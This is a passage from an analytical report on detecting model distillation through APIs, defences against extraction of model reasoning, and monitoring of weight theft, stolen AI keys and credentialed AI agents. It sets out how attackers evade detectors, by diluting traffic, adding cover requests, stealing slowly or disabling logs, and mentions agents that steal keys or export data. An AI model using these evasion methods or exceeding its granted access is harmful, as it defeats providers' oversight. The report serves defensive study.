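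A commentary from LawAI, a legal think tank, argues that if every breach of a provider's terms counted as theft, the concept would have no limit. It treats false identities and other ways around access limits as the more serious legal question. The distinction is also useful for detection, because evidence that supposedly unrelated accounts have one operator is a stronger reason to act than evidence that someone is collecting many answers.

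### Comparing a traffic window with normal traffic

Liu and colleagues' detector, published in June 2026, checks for changes in the overall mix of requests. It compares the embeddings in a new traffic window with those of 20 random samples of past harmless requests, then averages the results.

The measure of difference is maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. For a harmless sample *X* of *m* requests and a window *Y* of *n* requests, the squared MMD is:

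```
MMD²(X, Y)  =    1/(m(m−1)) × sum of k(x_i, x_j) over all i ≠ j
               + 1/(n(n−1)) × sum of k(y_i, y_j) over all i ≠ j
               − 2/(mn)     × sum of k(x_i, y_j) over all i and j

k(x, y)     =  e^(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)
```

The kernel *k* measures how similar two embeddings are, from 1 for identical embeddings down towards 0 for distant ones. The parameter *σ* sets how quickly *k* falls with distance. The researchers based *σ* on the typical distance between harmless requests, then averaged the results for half, one, two and four times that value. The first two lines of the formula are the average similarity within each group, and the third subtracts twice the average similarity between the groups. If the groups have the same mix of requests, the result is close to 0.

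A simplified kernel makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Suppose that *k* is 1 for two requests on the same topic and 0 otherwise. Harmless traffic is half coding and half writing, and the attacker asks only about data analysis. In large samples, the average similarity within the harmless traffic is 0.5, and the other terms depend on the attacker's share of the window:

| Attack share of the window | Similarity within the window | Similarity to harmless traffic | MMD² |
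|---|---|---|---|
| **0%** | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| **5%** | 0.454 | 0.475 | 0.004 |
| **10%** | 0.415 | 0.450 | 0.015 |
| **25%** | 0.344 | 0.375 | 0.094 |
| **100%** | 1.000 | 0 | 1.5 |

To set the threshold, the researchers drew 1,000 pairs of harmless samples, calculated the MMD² of each pair and took the 95th percentile. About 5% of harmless windows should exceed this threshold, and 5.3% did when each window was compared once. Averaging 20 comparisons per window lowered the false-positive rate to 0.3%, because the average varies less than the single comparisons used to set the threshold. Five comparisons worked as well. A builder who copies the method therefore can't infer the false-positive rate from the percentile and has to measure it on separate harmless traffic.

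The team tested the detector on 14 combinations of attack and normal requests, with 50 harmless windows per combination for each of three random seeds. That makes 2,100 harmless windows, so 0.3% is about six false alarms. The windows for each combination came from the same pool and could share requests, so the 0.3% figure is less certain than it would be with 2,100 independent windows.

### How dilution weakens the signal

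In the simplified example, halving the attack share from 10% to 5% cut the score to a quarter. This holds for any kernel. If attacks make up a share *ρ* of the window, then on average:

```
MMD²(harmless traffic, window)  =  ρ² × D
```

Here *D* is the score of a window containing only attacks. When attacks make up 5% of the window, the score is 1/400 of *D*. The detector can still pick up this signal if the window is large enough, because the random variation in MMD² between harmless samples shrinks roughly as 1/*n*, where *n* is the window size. The signal-to-noise ratio therefore depends on *ρ*² × *n*.

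This is why detection with windows of 1,500 requests rises so steeply, from 59.0% at a 5% share to 93.7% at 10%. Liu and colleagues also varied the window size on five of the 14 combinations, where detection with the largest windows was somewhat better at 5%:

| Requests in the window | Attack requests | ρ² × n | Windows flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| **100** | 5 | 0.25 | 1.2% |
| **100** | 10 | 1 | 4.8% |
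| **1,500** | 75 | 3.75 | 74.4% |
| **1,500** | 150 | 15 | 93.6% |

The 1.2% detection rate equals the highest false-positive rate in this experiment. Small windows therefore don't help detect a diluted attack, although they would give an earlier warning if they worked.

Suppose a provider handles 10 million requests a day and a campaign sends 100,000 of them, or 1%. A random window of 1,500 requests would contain only 15 from the campaign. To get the same *ρ*² × *n* as 75 attacks in 1,500, the window would need 37,500 requests. Larger windows reduce sampling noise but not real hour-to-hour changes in what customers ask for, and at some point those changes would hide the campaign.

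A better approach is to group accounts before scoring them, which raises the campaign's share. The provider could pool accounts that share a payment method, an address range or a prompt template, or start from clusters of similar conversations. If attacks make up 25% of a group, *ρ*² is 625 times as large as at 1%. But a group chosen because its members resemble each other will differ from random traffic even when everyone in it is honest, so the builder has to set the threshold using harmless groups formed in the same way.

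### Earlier detectors do worse on text

Liu and colleagues compared MMD with six other methods, including PRADA and Mahalanobis distance. PRADA, a detector designed for image classifiers, measures the distance between each query and the one nearest to it. It is based on the assumption that these distances follow a bell curve for an honest customer and that an attacker's artificial queries distort the curve. Mahalanobis distance measures how far a request lies from the average harmless one, allowing for features that normally vary together. The team averaged this distance over each window.

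| Method | Harmless windows flagged | 5% attacks | 10% attacks | 25% attacks | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MMD** | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% |
| **Mahalanobis distance** | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 100% |
| **PRADA** | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% |

Mahalanobis distance caught more of the most diluted attacks than MMD, but it also flagged 47 times as many harmless windows. Lowering MMD's threshold can also catch more attacks, with a better tradeoff between detection and false positives. On the five combinations, lowering it to the 90th percentile raised detection of 5% attacks from 74.4% to 83.6%, while false positives rose from 0% to 1.6%.

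The table shows PRADA after the researchers adapted it to text windows. The original version caught every attack on image classifiers without a false alarm. The text version flagged 51.6% of honest users' streams and 49.0% of attackers'. People's questions evidently don't form the bell curve that PRADA relies on.

Several older methods also detected deviations in only one direction. SEAT, for example, counts pairs of similar requests and flags accounts with too many. When Liu and colleagues modified it to also flag windows with too few, its average detection rate rose from 33.9% to 78.2%, and its false-positive rate rose from 7% to 13%. An attacker who draws sentences from an encyclopedia may send more varied requests than a customer with one narrow application, so a builder should check for both extremes.

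### When the reference pool contains attacks

A campaign that nobody has noticed can contaminate the pool of harmless traffic. The researchers tested the effect by adding attack requests to the pool and recalculating the threshold:

| Attack share of the pool | Harmless windows flagged | 5% attacks flagged | 10% attacks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0%** | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
| **1%** | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
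| **5%** | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
| **10%** | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

The formula for dilution explains these results. If attacks make up a share *c* of the pool, the average score becomes (*ρ* − *c*)² × *D*, so the detector responds to the size of the gap between the attack shares of the window and the pool. It flagged 57% to 63% of windows when the gap was five percentage points, whether the window or the pool had the larger share, and 90% to 94% when the gap was ten points. When the shares matched, it flagged about 1% or fewer.

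With 5% contamination, the detector flagged 62.7% of clean windows. Any operator would notice that many false alarms, but a provider with a contaminated pool may not have any clean windows to test on. If the campaign is still running at the same level, live traffic will match the pool and the detector won't raise alarms. The false alarms would begin only when the attacker stopped, and the operator might well blame the detector.

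Contamination of 1% is harder to notice because the false-positive rate doesn't change, even though detection of 5% attacks falls by about half. Alert counts wouldn't reveal the problem, so the operator would have to plant known attack requests in test windows and count how many the detector catches. Liu and colleagues suggest starting from a trusted pool and controlling what enters it later. A provider could build the pool from customers whose identity and business it has verified, although that would leave out some kinds of ordinary use.

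### Attackers who adapt

The team also tested attackers who chose requests to resemble normal traffic. These attackers were copying a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative, and they used a method called MeaeQ to select useful requests from encyclopedia text. One version of the attack penalized requests that would raise the MMD score, and another picked requests close to the harmless ones.

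| Attack | Detection at a 5% share | Accuracy of the copied model |
|---|---|---|
| **Original** | 84% | 76.4% |
| **With a penalty for a high MMD** | 70% | 67.4% |
| **Close to harmless requests** | 78% | 67.1% |

Once attacks made up 10% of the window, the detector caught every version of the attack. Adapting the attacks to evade detection also reduced the copy's accuracy gain over guessing by roughly a third. Guessing would be right about half the time on this task.

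This evidence is encouraging but limited, because it covers one simple task and two ways for an attacker to adapt. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger attacker could paraphrase requests or choose them from a larger pool. An attacker can also leave the copying requests unchanged and add harmless ones as cover. Diluting the copying requests to 5% of traffic takes 19 harmless requests for each one. This would be costly for an attacker who had to pay for them all, but a proxy service gets them from its other customers, who pay for their own use.

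### Film reviews in place of customers

Most of the harmless requests came from public datasets for the target model's task, and many of the attack requests came from encyclopedia text. It is easier to tell encyclopedia sentences from film reviews than to tell a rival's coding requests from those of honest programmers, and Anthropic says MiniMax and Moonshot targeted coding.

The 0.3% false-positive rate has a related weakness. Every harmless window came from the same dataset as the reference pool, so the test measured how much random samples of one kind of traffic differ, not how much honest customers differ from one another. A hospital's requests, for example, would differ from the service's average mix because they are all about medicine. If a provider scored each account separately, MMD would reliably detect that difference and flag the hospital, given enough requests in the window.

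Windows that mix all customers would have fewer such alarms because no single customer dominates them. But attacks would make up a smaller share of each window, and the mix changes when offices close in Europe or a large customer launches a product. The experiments had no such daily pattern. They also left out multi-turn conversations and requests from tool-using agents, two omissions that Liu and colleagues list among the limits of their study.

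Before relying on the detector, a provider can measure how much this matters by keeping some verified customers out of the reference pool, scoring their traffic in windows from different hours and days, and counting the alerts. The false-positive rate would probably be well above 0.3%. The published result is still useful for comparing methods, because all seven were tested on the same data.

### Anthropic's October 2026 defences

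Anthropic has since reported early evidence that new methods reduced the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99% (*Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, 2026). The figure refers to the tokens of Claude's reasoning that distillers extracted, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* divides the defences into three parts, only some of which involve detection:

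| Defence | What it does | Does it depend on detecting an attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| **Access limits** | Restrict how customers can reuse Claude's reasoning | No |
| **Two-stage classifier** | Blocks requests that try to extract the reasoning | Yes, from the request |
| **Bans, usage caps and charges** | Remove persistent abusers or raise their costs | Yes, from the account or network |

Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains the access limits. Claude's reasoning reaches API customers as an encrypted block, which they send back with each new message so that the model has the full context. Distillers found they could get Claude to decrypt and print the block by editing the earlier conversation. The API now checks that the block returns with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it. On some models, only the account that created a block, or a linked account, can use it,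 so distillers can't move harvested blocks to a new account after a ban.

This check has no anomaly score or threshold, and it applies equally to honest and dishonest customers. It can disrupt legitimate software that shortens old messages or changes tools partway through a conversation, so Anthropic has offered developers other ways to do both. On several models, the ban on editing applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic saw the most abuse from new accounts.

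The classifier is a cascade with a stated false-positive rate below 0.1%. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* reports that the classifier has blocked requests to translate earlier reasoning into another language or repeat it inside tags. Such requests are a good target for supervised learning because they are suspicious on their own, but a rival who wants only Claude's ordinary answers doesn't need to send them.

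Even at that rate, the classifier can block honest customers. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for some blocked requests, to make repeated attempts expensive. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) points out that honest customers may therefore pay for requests that get no answer.

Anthropic decides which accounts to ban by linking them through similar wording, payment methods and request timing. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts connected to distillation, sometimes within two hours of an operation starting.

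Anthropic introduced all three parts within a short period, so the 90 to 99% reduction is their combined effect, not the classifier's detection rate. The access limits alone could have produced much of it by closing the route distillers were using. Comparing old and new accounts on the models where the editing rule covers only new accounts could mislead, because abusers were already concentrated among new accounts and some may have moved to older ones after the change. A fairer test would apply the access limits to everyone, run the classifier in shadow mode, and count how many of the remaining attempts it flagged.

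The measurement also includes only extraction that Anthropic recognises, so it would fall if distillers switched to a method Anthropic doesn't know about, even if the real amount didn't. KultureGeek adds that distillers may have moved to other providers, and that Anthropic has not yet faced an extremely sophisticated and persistent attack on the new system.

OpenAI's figures also reflect several safeguards combined. *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that automated attackers recovered reasoning from an earlier request 54.0% of the time on GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time on GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI protects the reasoning with model training, classifiers and API restrictions, and investigates coordinated campaigns separately. Its test has an advantage over Anthropic's measurement because OpenAI ran the attacks itself and knew how many had been tried, but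 it doesn't show whether real attackers would use the same methods.

Hiding a model's reasoning may not be enough to stop copying. OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports that OpenAI trained two copies of a student model, one on exact reasoning and one on what users normally see. The copy trained on exact reasoning usually did better at first, but after further training it was ahead only when both could use the most computing power tested. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, likewise found that data easily available from current APIs can be as useful to a copier as the full hidden reasoning, and suggest that defences covering batches of requests could work better. Providers therefore still need to find copiers who collect ordinary answers.

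### Telling heavy users from copiers

Request volume can't distinguish model copying from legitimate heavy use. A retailer translating its catalogue, a software company with hundreds of agents and a rival laboratory copying the model may all send millions of requests. Repetition can't distinguish them either, because the retailer uses the same template all night.

The content of the requests provides some evidence of copying. An honest business usually repeats a job on new material, such as the next product description. A copier wants examples that cover an ability, so the tasks may vary widely while the instructions around them stay the same. Requests to grade answers against a rubric or explain every step of the reasoning also raise suspicion. But software developers also generate varied test cases and use models to grade them.

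A sudden switch to a new model can also be a sign of copying. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. A switch by one account is weak evidence, because honest developers also move to new models. It is stronger evidence of coordination when hundreds of accounts with different owners switch in the same hour and send the same prompts.

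Signs of hidden coordination are more useful because an honest heavy user has little reason to pose as thousands of unrelated people. A large company normally has a contract, and its accounts belong to one organisation. Suppose that a provider has 2,000 heavy accounts, of which 20 belong to copiers. Among copiers, 80% share a payment method with accounts registered to other people, compared with 1% of honest users. Among the accounts that share one, 90% of the copiers' and 10% of the honest users' also send nearly identical prompts:

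| Evidence required | Copiers' accounts | Honest accounts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Heavy use** | 20 | 1,980 | 1% |
| **And a shared payment method** | 16 | 20 | 44% |
| **And nearly identical prompts** | 14 | 2 | 88% |

The figures are invented, and the last step is optimistic because honest people who share a payment card often work together, as in a university laboratory, and so probably share prompts too. If half of them did, about ten honest accounts would remain and precision would fall below 60%. The provider could settle many of these cases by asking the customers who they are. Anthropic has already tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the categories that false applicants had exploited most.

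Research on AI is especially difficult to classify, because honest researchers also train models. According to *Anthropic начала массово блокировать платящих пользователей при попытках обучения* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, a doctoral student at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology complained that Anthropic had switched him to an older model and ended his sessions after he used Claude to automate an experiment. He said that a different, openly available model had generated his training data, while Claude only submitted jobs and analysed the results. Anthropic had not commented, so it isn't clear what triggered the restrictions or whether they were a mistake.

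OKdiario reports that OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week over suspected copying. If 1% of 10,000 such actions were mistaken, OpenAI would wrongly act against 100 honest customers a week. A provider that is unsure about an account can slow it down or ask for proof of identity before banning it.

The US agencies also recommend that a provider that suspects distillation subtly alter its answers to make them less useful as training data. A copier may notice, since the agencies report that Chinese companies check the quality of answers for such countermeasures. An honest customer who is wrongly suspected probably has no such checks and may build a product on the worsened answers, whereas a wrongly banned customer at least knows that something has happened and can appeal.

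## Monitoring access to model weights, training data and credentials

Someone who downloads a model's weights can run the model without the provider's classifiers or bans, whereas a rival that copies it through the API gets only its answers. The thief may be a dishonest employee, an intruder with an employee's password, or an AI agent that has found a key. None of them has to send the model a request, so the provider has to look for evidence of the theft in its access logs.

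### Baselines for people, roles and service accounts

Access logs, like the CloudTrail entry shown earlier, record identity, object, time, place and volume. The identity field shows which credential was used, not who used it, so an intruder with a stolen password appears under the employee's name. Detecting the intruder therefore depends on the other four fields.

The builder first has to decide whose past activity to compare each entry with:

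| Baseline | What counts as unusual | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **One person** | An engineer opens a dataset for the first time, at 3 a.m. | New employees have no history |
| **One role** | A designer downloads ten times as much as other designers | Some people do a job that nobody else does |
| **One service account** (an identity used by software) | A backup program lists the company's passwords | Every software update can change the pattern |

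Service accounts are usually the easiest to model because a program repeats the same few operations. Google Cloud's *Overview of Event Threat Detection* describes two alerts that apply only to service accounts, one for a new type of API call and one for a new client program, while its alert for a new location also covers people. Engineers often try new tools, so the first two alerts would probably raise many false alarms if they covered engineers too.

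A new employee's baseline can start from the role and shift towards their own history as it accumulates:

```
baseline  =  w × own average  +  (1 − w) × role average
w         =  n / (n + k)
```

Here *n* is the number of days of history, and *k* is the variance of one person's daily totals divided by the variance between people's long-run averages. If the standard deviation is 2 GB for daily totals and 1 GB for people's averages, *k* is 4/1 = 4. Someone who has averaged 7 GB over their first four days, in a role where the average is 5 GB, then has a weight *w* of 4/(4 + 4) = 0.5 and a baseline of 6 GB.

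A provider also needs separate baselines for different destinations. Serving machines load the weights whenever they start, so large transfers inside the data centre are routine. In a company-wide total, these transfers would hide a much smaller one to a laptop.

### Why there are too few thefts to learn from

A supervised classifier would need many labelled examples of theft, and hardly any are available. Glasser and Lindauer, in *Bridging the Gap*, explain that an organisation can collect real examples only by monitoring its own staff, and that privacy and confidentiality make those records hard to share. They describe technical logs of real insider attacks as rare or non-existent. A single AI company may never have had its weights stolen, or may not have detected the theft.

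Most researchers therefore use the CERT dataset from Carnegie Mellon University, which contains synthetic logs of an invented company's logins, emails, web visits, file access and removable drive use. According to *Insight-LLM* (2025), one version covers 1,000 employees and 32,770,222 activities. Experts inserted 7,316 malicious activities by 70 of those employees, about one in every 4,500 activities.

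Even this dataset has few malicious examples to train on. *Insider Threat Detection Using GCN and Bi-LSTM* (2025) used a larger version, and its training data had 84 sequences with malicious activity and 146,721 without. Some researchers create more examples of the rare class. *MambaITD* (2025), for instance, uses SMOTE, which generates new examples by blending existing ones. Blending two examples of theft by USB drive produces another example of theft by USB drive, so it can't teach a classifier about other methods. Glasser and Lindauer wrote each of their attack scenarios individually and acknowledge that they produced relatively few different kinds.

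They also explain that a builder can use synthetic logs to check that a detector flags employees in the top 0.1% for use of removable drives. The logs are not evidence that such employees are more likely to be thieves, because the dataset's makers decided how thieves would behave. Most of the settings for normal behaviour were also largely guesses, and the data was much cleaner than the real logs that the same research programme later used.

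The CERT dataset is also dated. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) notes that it has no chat threads, software tickets or pull requests (proposed code changes), where much of an AI company's work now takes place. Builders can still use CERT to find software errors and compare two methods under the same conditions, but it can't replace a record of how a company's own staff use its weights and training data.

Test data can combine real normal activity with simulated attacks. Wallnau, Lindauer and colleagues inserted fictional malicious activity into logs of real users (*Simulating Malicious Insiders in Real Host-Monitored User Data*). An AI provider could go further and have a trusted employee copy a dummy file the size of its weights, quickly in one test and slowly in another. The normal activity would be real, but the thief's behaviour would still be a guess.

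### Detectors on synthetic employees

*Chimera* (2025) tested how much results on CERT are specific to that dataset. The researchers had language-model agents play the staff of a technology company, a financial firm and a medical institution, with 20 employees each, for a simulated month that included 15 kinds of attack. Five security experts rated the realism of sample entries from 1 to 5. The new logs averaged 4.20 and CERT averaged 1.78. CERT scored low mainly because its text is close to meaningless. Its daily activity pattern looked normal, so the low rating matters less for a detector that ignores text.

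The team tested four detectors on both datasets. The best on CERT was DS-IID, which combines an autoencoder with a classifier. The last column below isn't in the paper but follows approximately from its accuracy, precision and recall:

| Dataset | Attacks caught | Precision | Approximate false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CERT** | 95% | 96% | 2% |
| **Medical institution** | 78% | 86% | 5% |
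| **Financial firm** | 79% | 78% | 23% |
| **Technology company** | 95% | 73% | 27% |

These detectors score each employee's activity one day at a time, so in a company of 1,000 people, a 2% false-positive rate means about 20 false alerts a day, and a 27% rate means about 270. For comparison, the median organisation gets roughly 100 security alerts a day from all sources, according to *From Hype to ROI* (2026).

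The precision figures are also inflated because, by the same calculation, attacks made up between a quarter and a half of the items used for each row. If one employee-day in 10,000 were malicious, the 96% precision on CERT would fall to about 0.5%.

*A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) reports false alarms per day, which is a more useful measure for staffing a review team. On 76,622 employee-days from CERT, 966 of them malicious, a baseline of rules and thresholds raised 79.72 false alarms a day. The full system, which combines several kinds of evidence, raised 6.32. A third method, based on general-purpose text embeddings, raised only 0.42 but found almost none of the malicious employees.

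The highest precision of any version on single days was 22.5%. That version used only email and was worse at identifying the people involved. CERT is not a real enterprise dataset, although the paper describes it as one, so the fall from 80 false alarms to 6 still has to be confirmed with data from real staff.

Another difficulty is that the logs show no activity for an employee in most hours of most days. An autoencoder trained on such logs can get a low reconstruction error by learning to predict zeros. Beadles and Cain (2026), in *Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data*, gave their autoencoder two inputs for each time slot: whether there was any activity, and how much. They counted the error in the amount only for slots with activity.

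On the CERT dataset, whether an activity was new for the person contributed most to detecting short attacks, while the amount of activity began to help with longer ones. Adding noise made the amount less reliable. This suggests that a builder should score a person's first use of a removable drive separately from copying more than usual.

Their setup was easier than real monitoring because they trained on the malicious employees' own activity before and after each attack, leaving out a week on either side. A real operator doesn't know when an attack begins, so couldn't select training data this way. They also chose the weights of the two scores that worked best on the test data, so the results are probably somewhat optimistic.

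### Rules, statistics and language models on login records

In August 2026, Henshaw and Karmakar's *From Noise to Signal* compared three approaches on the same login activity. Wazuh, a security monitoring tool, applied fixed rules. OpenSearch's anomaly detector used a random cut forest, a relative of the isolation forest, to find statistical departures from past activity. Language models read a description of each case and rated how suspicious it was.

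The test had 75 scenarios, of which 24 were normal and 51 anomalous. Twenty of the anomalous ones were borderline, such as several failed logins followed by a successful one from the same address.

| Detector | Anomalies caught | Borderline cases caught | Normal cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 88.2% | 80% | 8.3% (2 of 24) |
| **Qwen 2.5 7B** | 68.6% | 55% | 4.2% (1 of 24) |
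| **Wazuh rules** | 31.4% | 20% | 4.2% (1 of 24) |
| **OpenSearch statistics** | 25.5% | 15% | 0% (0 of 24) |

The gap in detection is large, but the comparison favoured the language models. Wazuh and OpenSearch worked from log data, while the models got a written summary in which somebody had already picked out the relevant events. A description such as "Multiple failed logins followed by a success" is already nearly a diagnosis. The models' instructions also listed seven warning signs, including perfectly timed retries and impossible travel. In live use, another program would have to write these summaries from millions of entries, and it could leave out a relevant event.

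The false-positive rates are too imprecise to rank the detectors. With 24 normal cases, a detector that raised no false alarms could still have a true false-positive rate of up to about 12%.

A third language model, GPT-OSS 20B, failed to answer in the required format in 53 of 75 cases. It was right in 21 of the other 22. If the failures are counted as misses, it caught only 31.4% of the anomalies, the same as the rules. Anyone building a monitor with a language model therefore has to decide how the monitor will handle unusable answers.

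The results support using a language model as a second check on cases that another detector has already assembled, as Henshaw and Karmakar propose, but they are weak evidence for replacing the rules.

### A slow theft

A patient thief can keep each day's activity close to normal. In this hypothetical example, an employee normally transfers 5 GB a day, with a standard deviation of 2 GB. The employee starts stealing a 1 TB weights file, roughly the size of a model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each, by adding 2 GB a day:

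```
one day         2 / 2                   =   1 standard deviation above normal
30-day total    (30 × 2) / (2 × √30)    =   60 / 10.95   ≈   5.5 standard deviations
whole file      1,000 GB / 2 GB         =   500 days
```

When someone steals data at a steady rate, the amount stolen grows in proportion to the number of days, but the random variation in total transfers grows only with the square root of that number, because busy and quiet days partly cancel out. A theft that is almost undetectable in one day's total can therefore be obvious in a month's.

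Suppose the alert threshold is three standard deviations above the average and the totals follow a normal distribution. An honest employee exceeds it in about 0.13% of checks. The thief exceeds the daily threshold on about 2.3% of days, or once every six weeks, and an analyst who looks at one of those days will see only slightly more activity than usual. The 30-day threshold catches the thief about 99% of the time, but by then the thief has taken 60 GB, or 6% of the file.

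The figure of 5.5 is correct only if days are independent. Real workloads come in projects, so busy days tend to cluster. If every pair of days had a correlation of 0.2, the standard deviation of the 30-day total would rise from 11 to 29 GB, and the theft would raise the total by only 2.1 standard deviations. Waiting longer would barely help, since this number could never exceed about 2.2. A builder should therefore measure how much honest employees' 30-day totals vary instead of calculating it from daily figures.

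A baseline that updates itself can also hide a long-running theft. If the system recalculates the average each month from the previous 30 days, the thief's baseline rises from 5 GB to 7 GB in the second month, and the theft looks normal. Henshaw and Karmakar warn that statistical detectors can come to treat persistent behaviour as normal in this way. Keeping an older baseline for comparison helps, as does comparing employees with others in the same role. But if the long-run averages of people in that role have a standard deviation of 1 GB, a thief who averages 7 GB instead of 5 is only two standard deviations above the group's mean, and many honest employees will be too.

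Common ways of combining evidence can miss a thief who takes data slowly. Beadles and Cain combined the scores from a long attack by emphasising its most extreme periods, which works when a few days stand out, but no days stand out in a slow theft. Uetz and colleagues counted how many different rules had fired, but a slow thief may not trigger any. The system instead has to add up the amounts taken over several weeks.

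Monitoring the volume of data transferred does not help detect credential theft, because a password takes up a few dozen bytes and a thief needs to copy it only once.

### Transfer caps, second approvals and decoys

A fixed cap doesn't need to learn what is normal, and it can't drift upwards as a theft continues. A cap of 200 GB per 30 days would stop the thief above on day 29. An honest employee who averages 150 GB over the same period would almost never reach it if the amounts moved each day were independent. A daily cap is much weaker in this case, because a limit of 10 GB would never block someone who moves 7 GB a day. It would still ensure that taking 1 TB through one account lasts at least 100 days, whatever the thief does to look normal.

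Two-person approval requires a second person to agree before anyone can export the weights, so one dishonest employee or one stolen password isn't enough to take them. The protection depends on the second person checking each request. If approvers receive fifty requests a day and agree to them all, the control does little except create a record.

Decoys are fakes that nobody needs for their work, such as a folder labelled as next year's model weights or a false API key left where an intruder would look. Opening a decoy file or trying a decoy key raises an alert. CERT's simulated company includes decoy files, based on earlier research into intruders who search through another person's account. The figures for these files came from a published study of real users, while the simulation's other settings were guessed.

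| Control | Strongest against | Weakest when |
|---|---|---|
| **Transfer cap** | Bulk copying, whatever the method | Many people have good reasons to exceed it |
| **Approval by two people** | A single dishonest employee or stolen password | Approvers agree without checking |
| **Decoy** | Intruders who explore an unfamiliar system | The thief already knows which file is real |
| **Learned baseline** | Misuse of access that the person is allowed to have | The theft looks like ordinary work |

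A written rule is better than a model learned from data when the company can say in advance what should never happen, such as an employee copying the full weights to a laptop. A learned model might score the first violation as only mildly unusual. For weights, blocking also matters more than detecting, because the company can't get a stolen copy back. An alert that an analyst reads the next morning would come too late to stop a fast download.

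Training data is harder to protect this way because researchers need to read large amounts of it and their needs change with each project. Strict caps would produce constant requests for exceptions. A learned baseline suits training data better, perhaps with a cap set far above normal use as a backstop.

### What cloud providers flag when someone steals a key

An API key works for whoever holds it, so criminals who steal one can use an AI model at the key owner's expense. This is known as LLMjacking, and the requests appear to come from the legitimate customer.

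AWS's *GuardDuty AI Protection finding types* describes how Amazon's threat-detection service looks for unusual use of AI models. The service builds a baseline for each identity and account, covering which models they call, through which API, from which addresses and with which client program. A call from a new address or to a model that the identity has never used can trigger an alert. An unusual number of tokens can trigger one only if other signals are also unusual, which should prevent some false alarms when a customer is merely busier than normal.

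Microsoft's *Alerts for AI services* lists alerts for changes in access patterns, unusual volumes and many identical requests. The access-pattern alert can fire on valid requests if they differ enough from earlier ones. Another alert, still in preview, looks for kinds of sensitive information that an application's answers have not contained before. It stays off during a new application's first weeks because there is no baseline yet, so a thief who gets in then would not trigger it.

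Alongside these learned baselines, the companies have alerts for specific warning signs. The severity levels they assign by default suggest which alerts they trust more:

| What triggers the alert | Provider | Basis | Default severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Use of a key that someone has posted publicly** | Google Cloud | Fixed condition | High |
| **Activity in an AI service by an account unused for over 180 days** | Google Cloud | Fixed condition | High |
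| **A request from the anonymity network Tor** | Microsoft | Fixed condition | High |
| **A change in the pattern of access** | Microsoft | Baseline | Medium |
| **Use of an AI service from a new location** | Google Cloud | Baseline | Low |
| **A model call unlike the identity's earlier ones** | AWS | Baseline | Low |

Severity is the company's judgement of how serious an alert is, not a measurement of its precision. The pattern still makes sense, because a dormant account that suddenly calls an AI model has few innocent explanations, while a new location may only mean that an employee is travelling. Elastic's *Unusual Country For a GCP Event* (2025), a rule for Google's cloud service, lists manual troubleshooting and changes to automated scripts among the causes of false alarms.

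A rule can also describe a sequence of actions. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Foundation Model Enumeration Followed by Invocation via Long-Term Key* (2026) raises an alert when somebody uses a long-term key to list the available models and then calls one within 15 minutes. Most legitimate software uses short-lived credentials and is already set up to call a particular model, whereas a thief has to find out which models the key can access. The rule is so simple that a thief could easily avoid it by guessing a popular model's name instead of listing the models, or by waiting more than 15 minutes before calling one.

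Intruders may also try to widen their access or hide it. AWS's *Resource Hijacking* notes that some try to raise an account's request limit. AWS's *GuardDuty IAM finding types* includes a medium-severity alert for switching off the logging of model calls. This alert deserves more attention than its rating suggests, because a detector that relies on those logs stops working without them.

A fixed spending cap limits the loss from stolen credentials even if every detector fails, though it doesn't identify the thief. AWS lets customers set a budget that automatically tightens permissions when spending passes a threshold. It also recommends restricting which identities can call which models.

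### AI agents that hold credentials

AI agents increasingly use their own credentials to read databases, change code and call other services. A normal service account repeats a few operations, but an agent may do something different for every task. Its baseline is therefore broad, which makes unusual actions harder to distinguish from useful ones. If many employees share one agent account, the log may not show who requested an action.

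Google Cloud has alerts for specific actions that an agent might take with its access, most of them marked as previews. An agent that fetches a service account's token, which would let it act as that account, triggers a low-severity alert. An agent that exports a live database to storage outside the organisation triggers a high-severity one. If an agent looks up its own account's permissions, the alert is low severity if the request was authorised and high if it wasn't. These alerts mostly concern the action itself, so they don't require deciding what is normal for an agent.

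*ADR* (2026) gives rare figures from a monitor of AI agents in live use at a company. Two automated stages selected suspicious sessions, and analysts then reviewed them:

| Analysts' decision | Share of alerts | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| **Real problem** | 34% | An exposed credential |
| **Correctly flagged but not malicious** | 17% | The company's own security testers at work |
| **False alarm** | 49% | A long session analysing a large codebase |

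A precision of 34% is good for a detector of rare events, and it rises to 51% if the security testers count as correct detections. These figures don't cover sessions that the first two stages passed as harmless. Exposed credentials are also among the easier threats to find, since many keys have a recognisable format. Other kinds of attack were extremely rare in the live data, so the monitor's performance on them is much less certain.

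It is useful to include the user's role in the data for monitoring an agent, because the same command may be routine for a security engineer and alarming from someone in the accounts department. But exempting everyone labelled as a tester would protect an intruder who took over a tester's account, so lowering the anomaly score for testers' activity is safer than suppressing the alerts.

### How the July 2026 break-in was noticed

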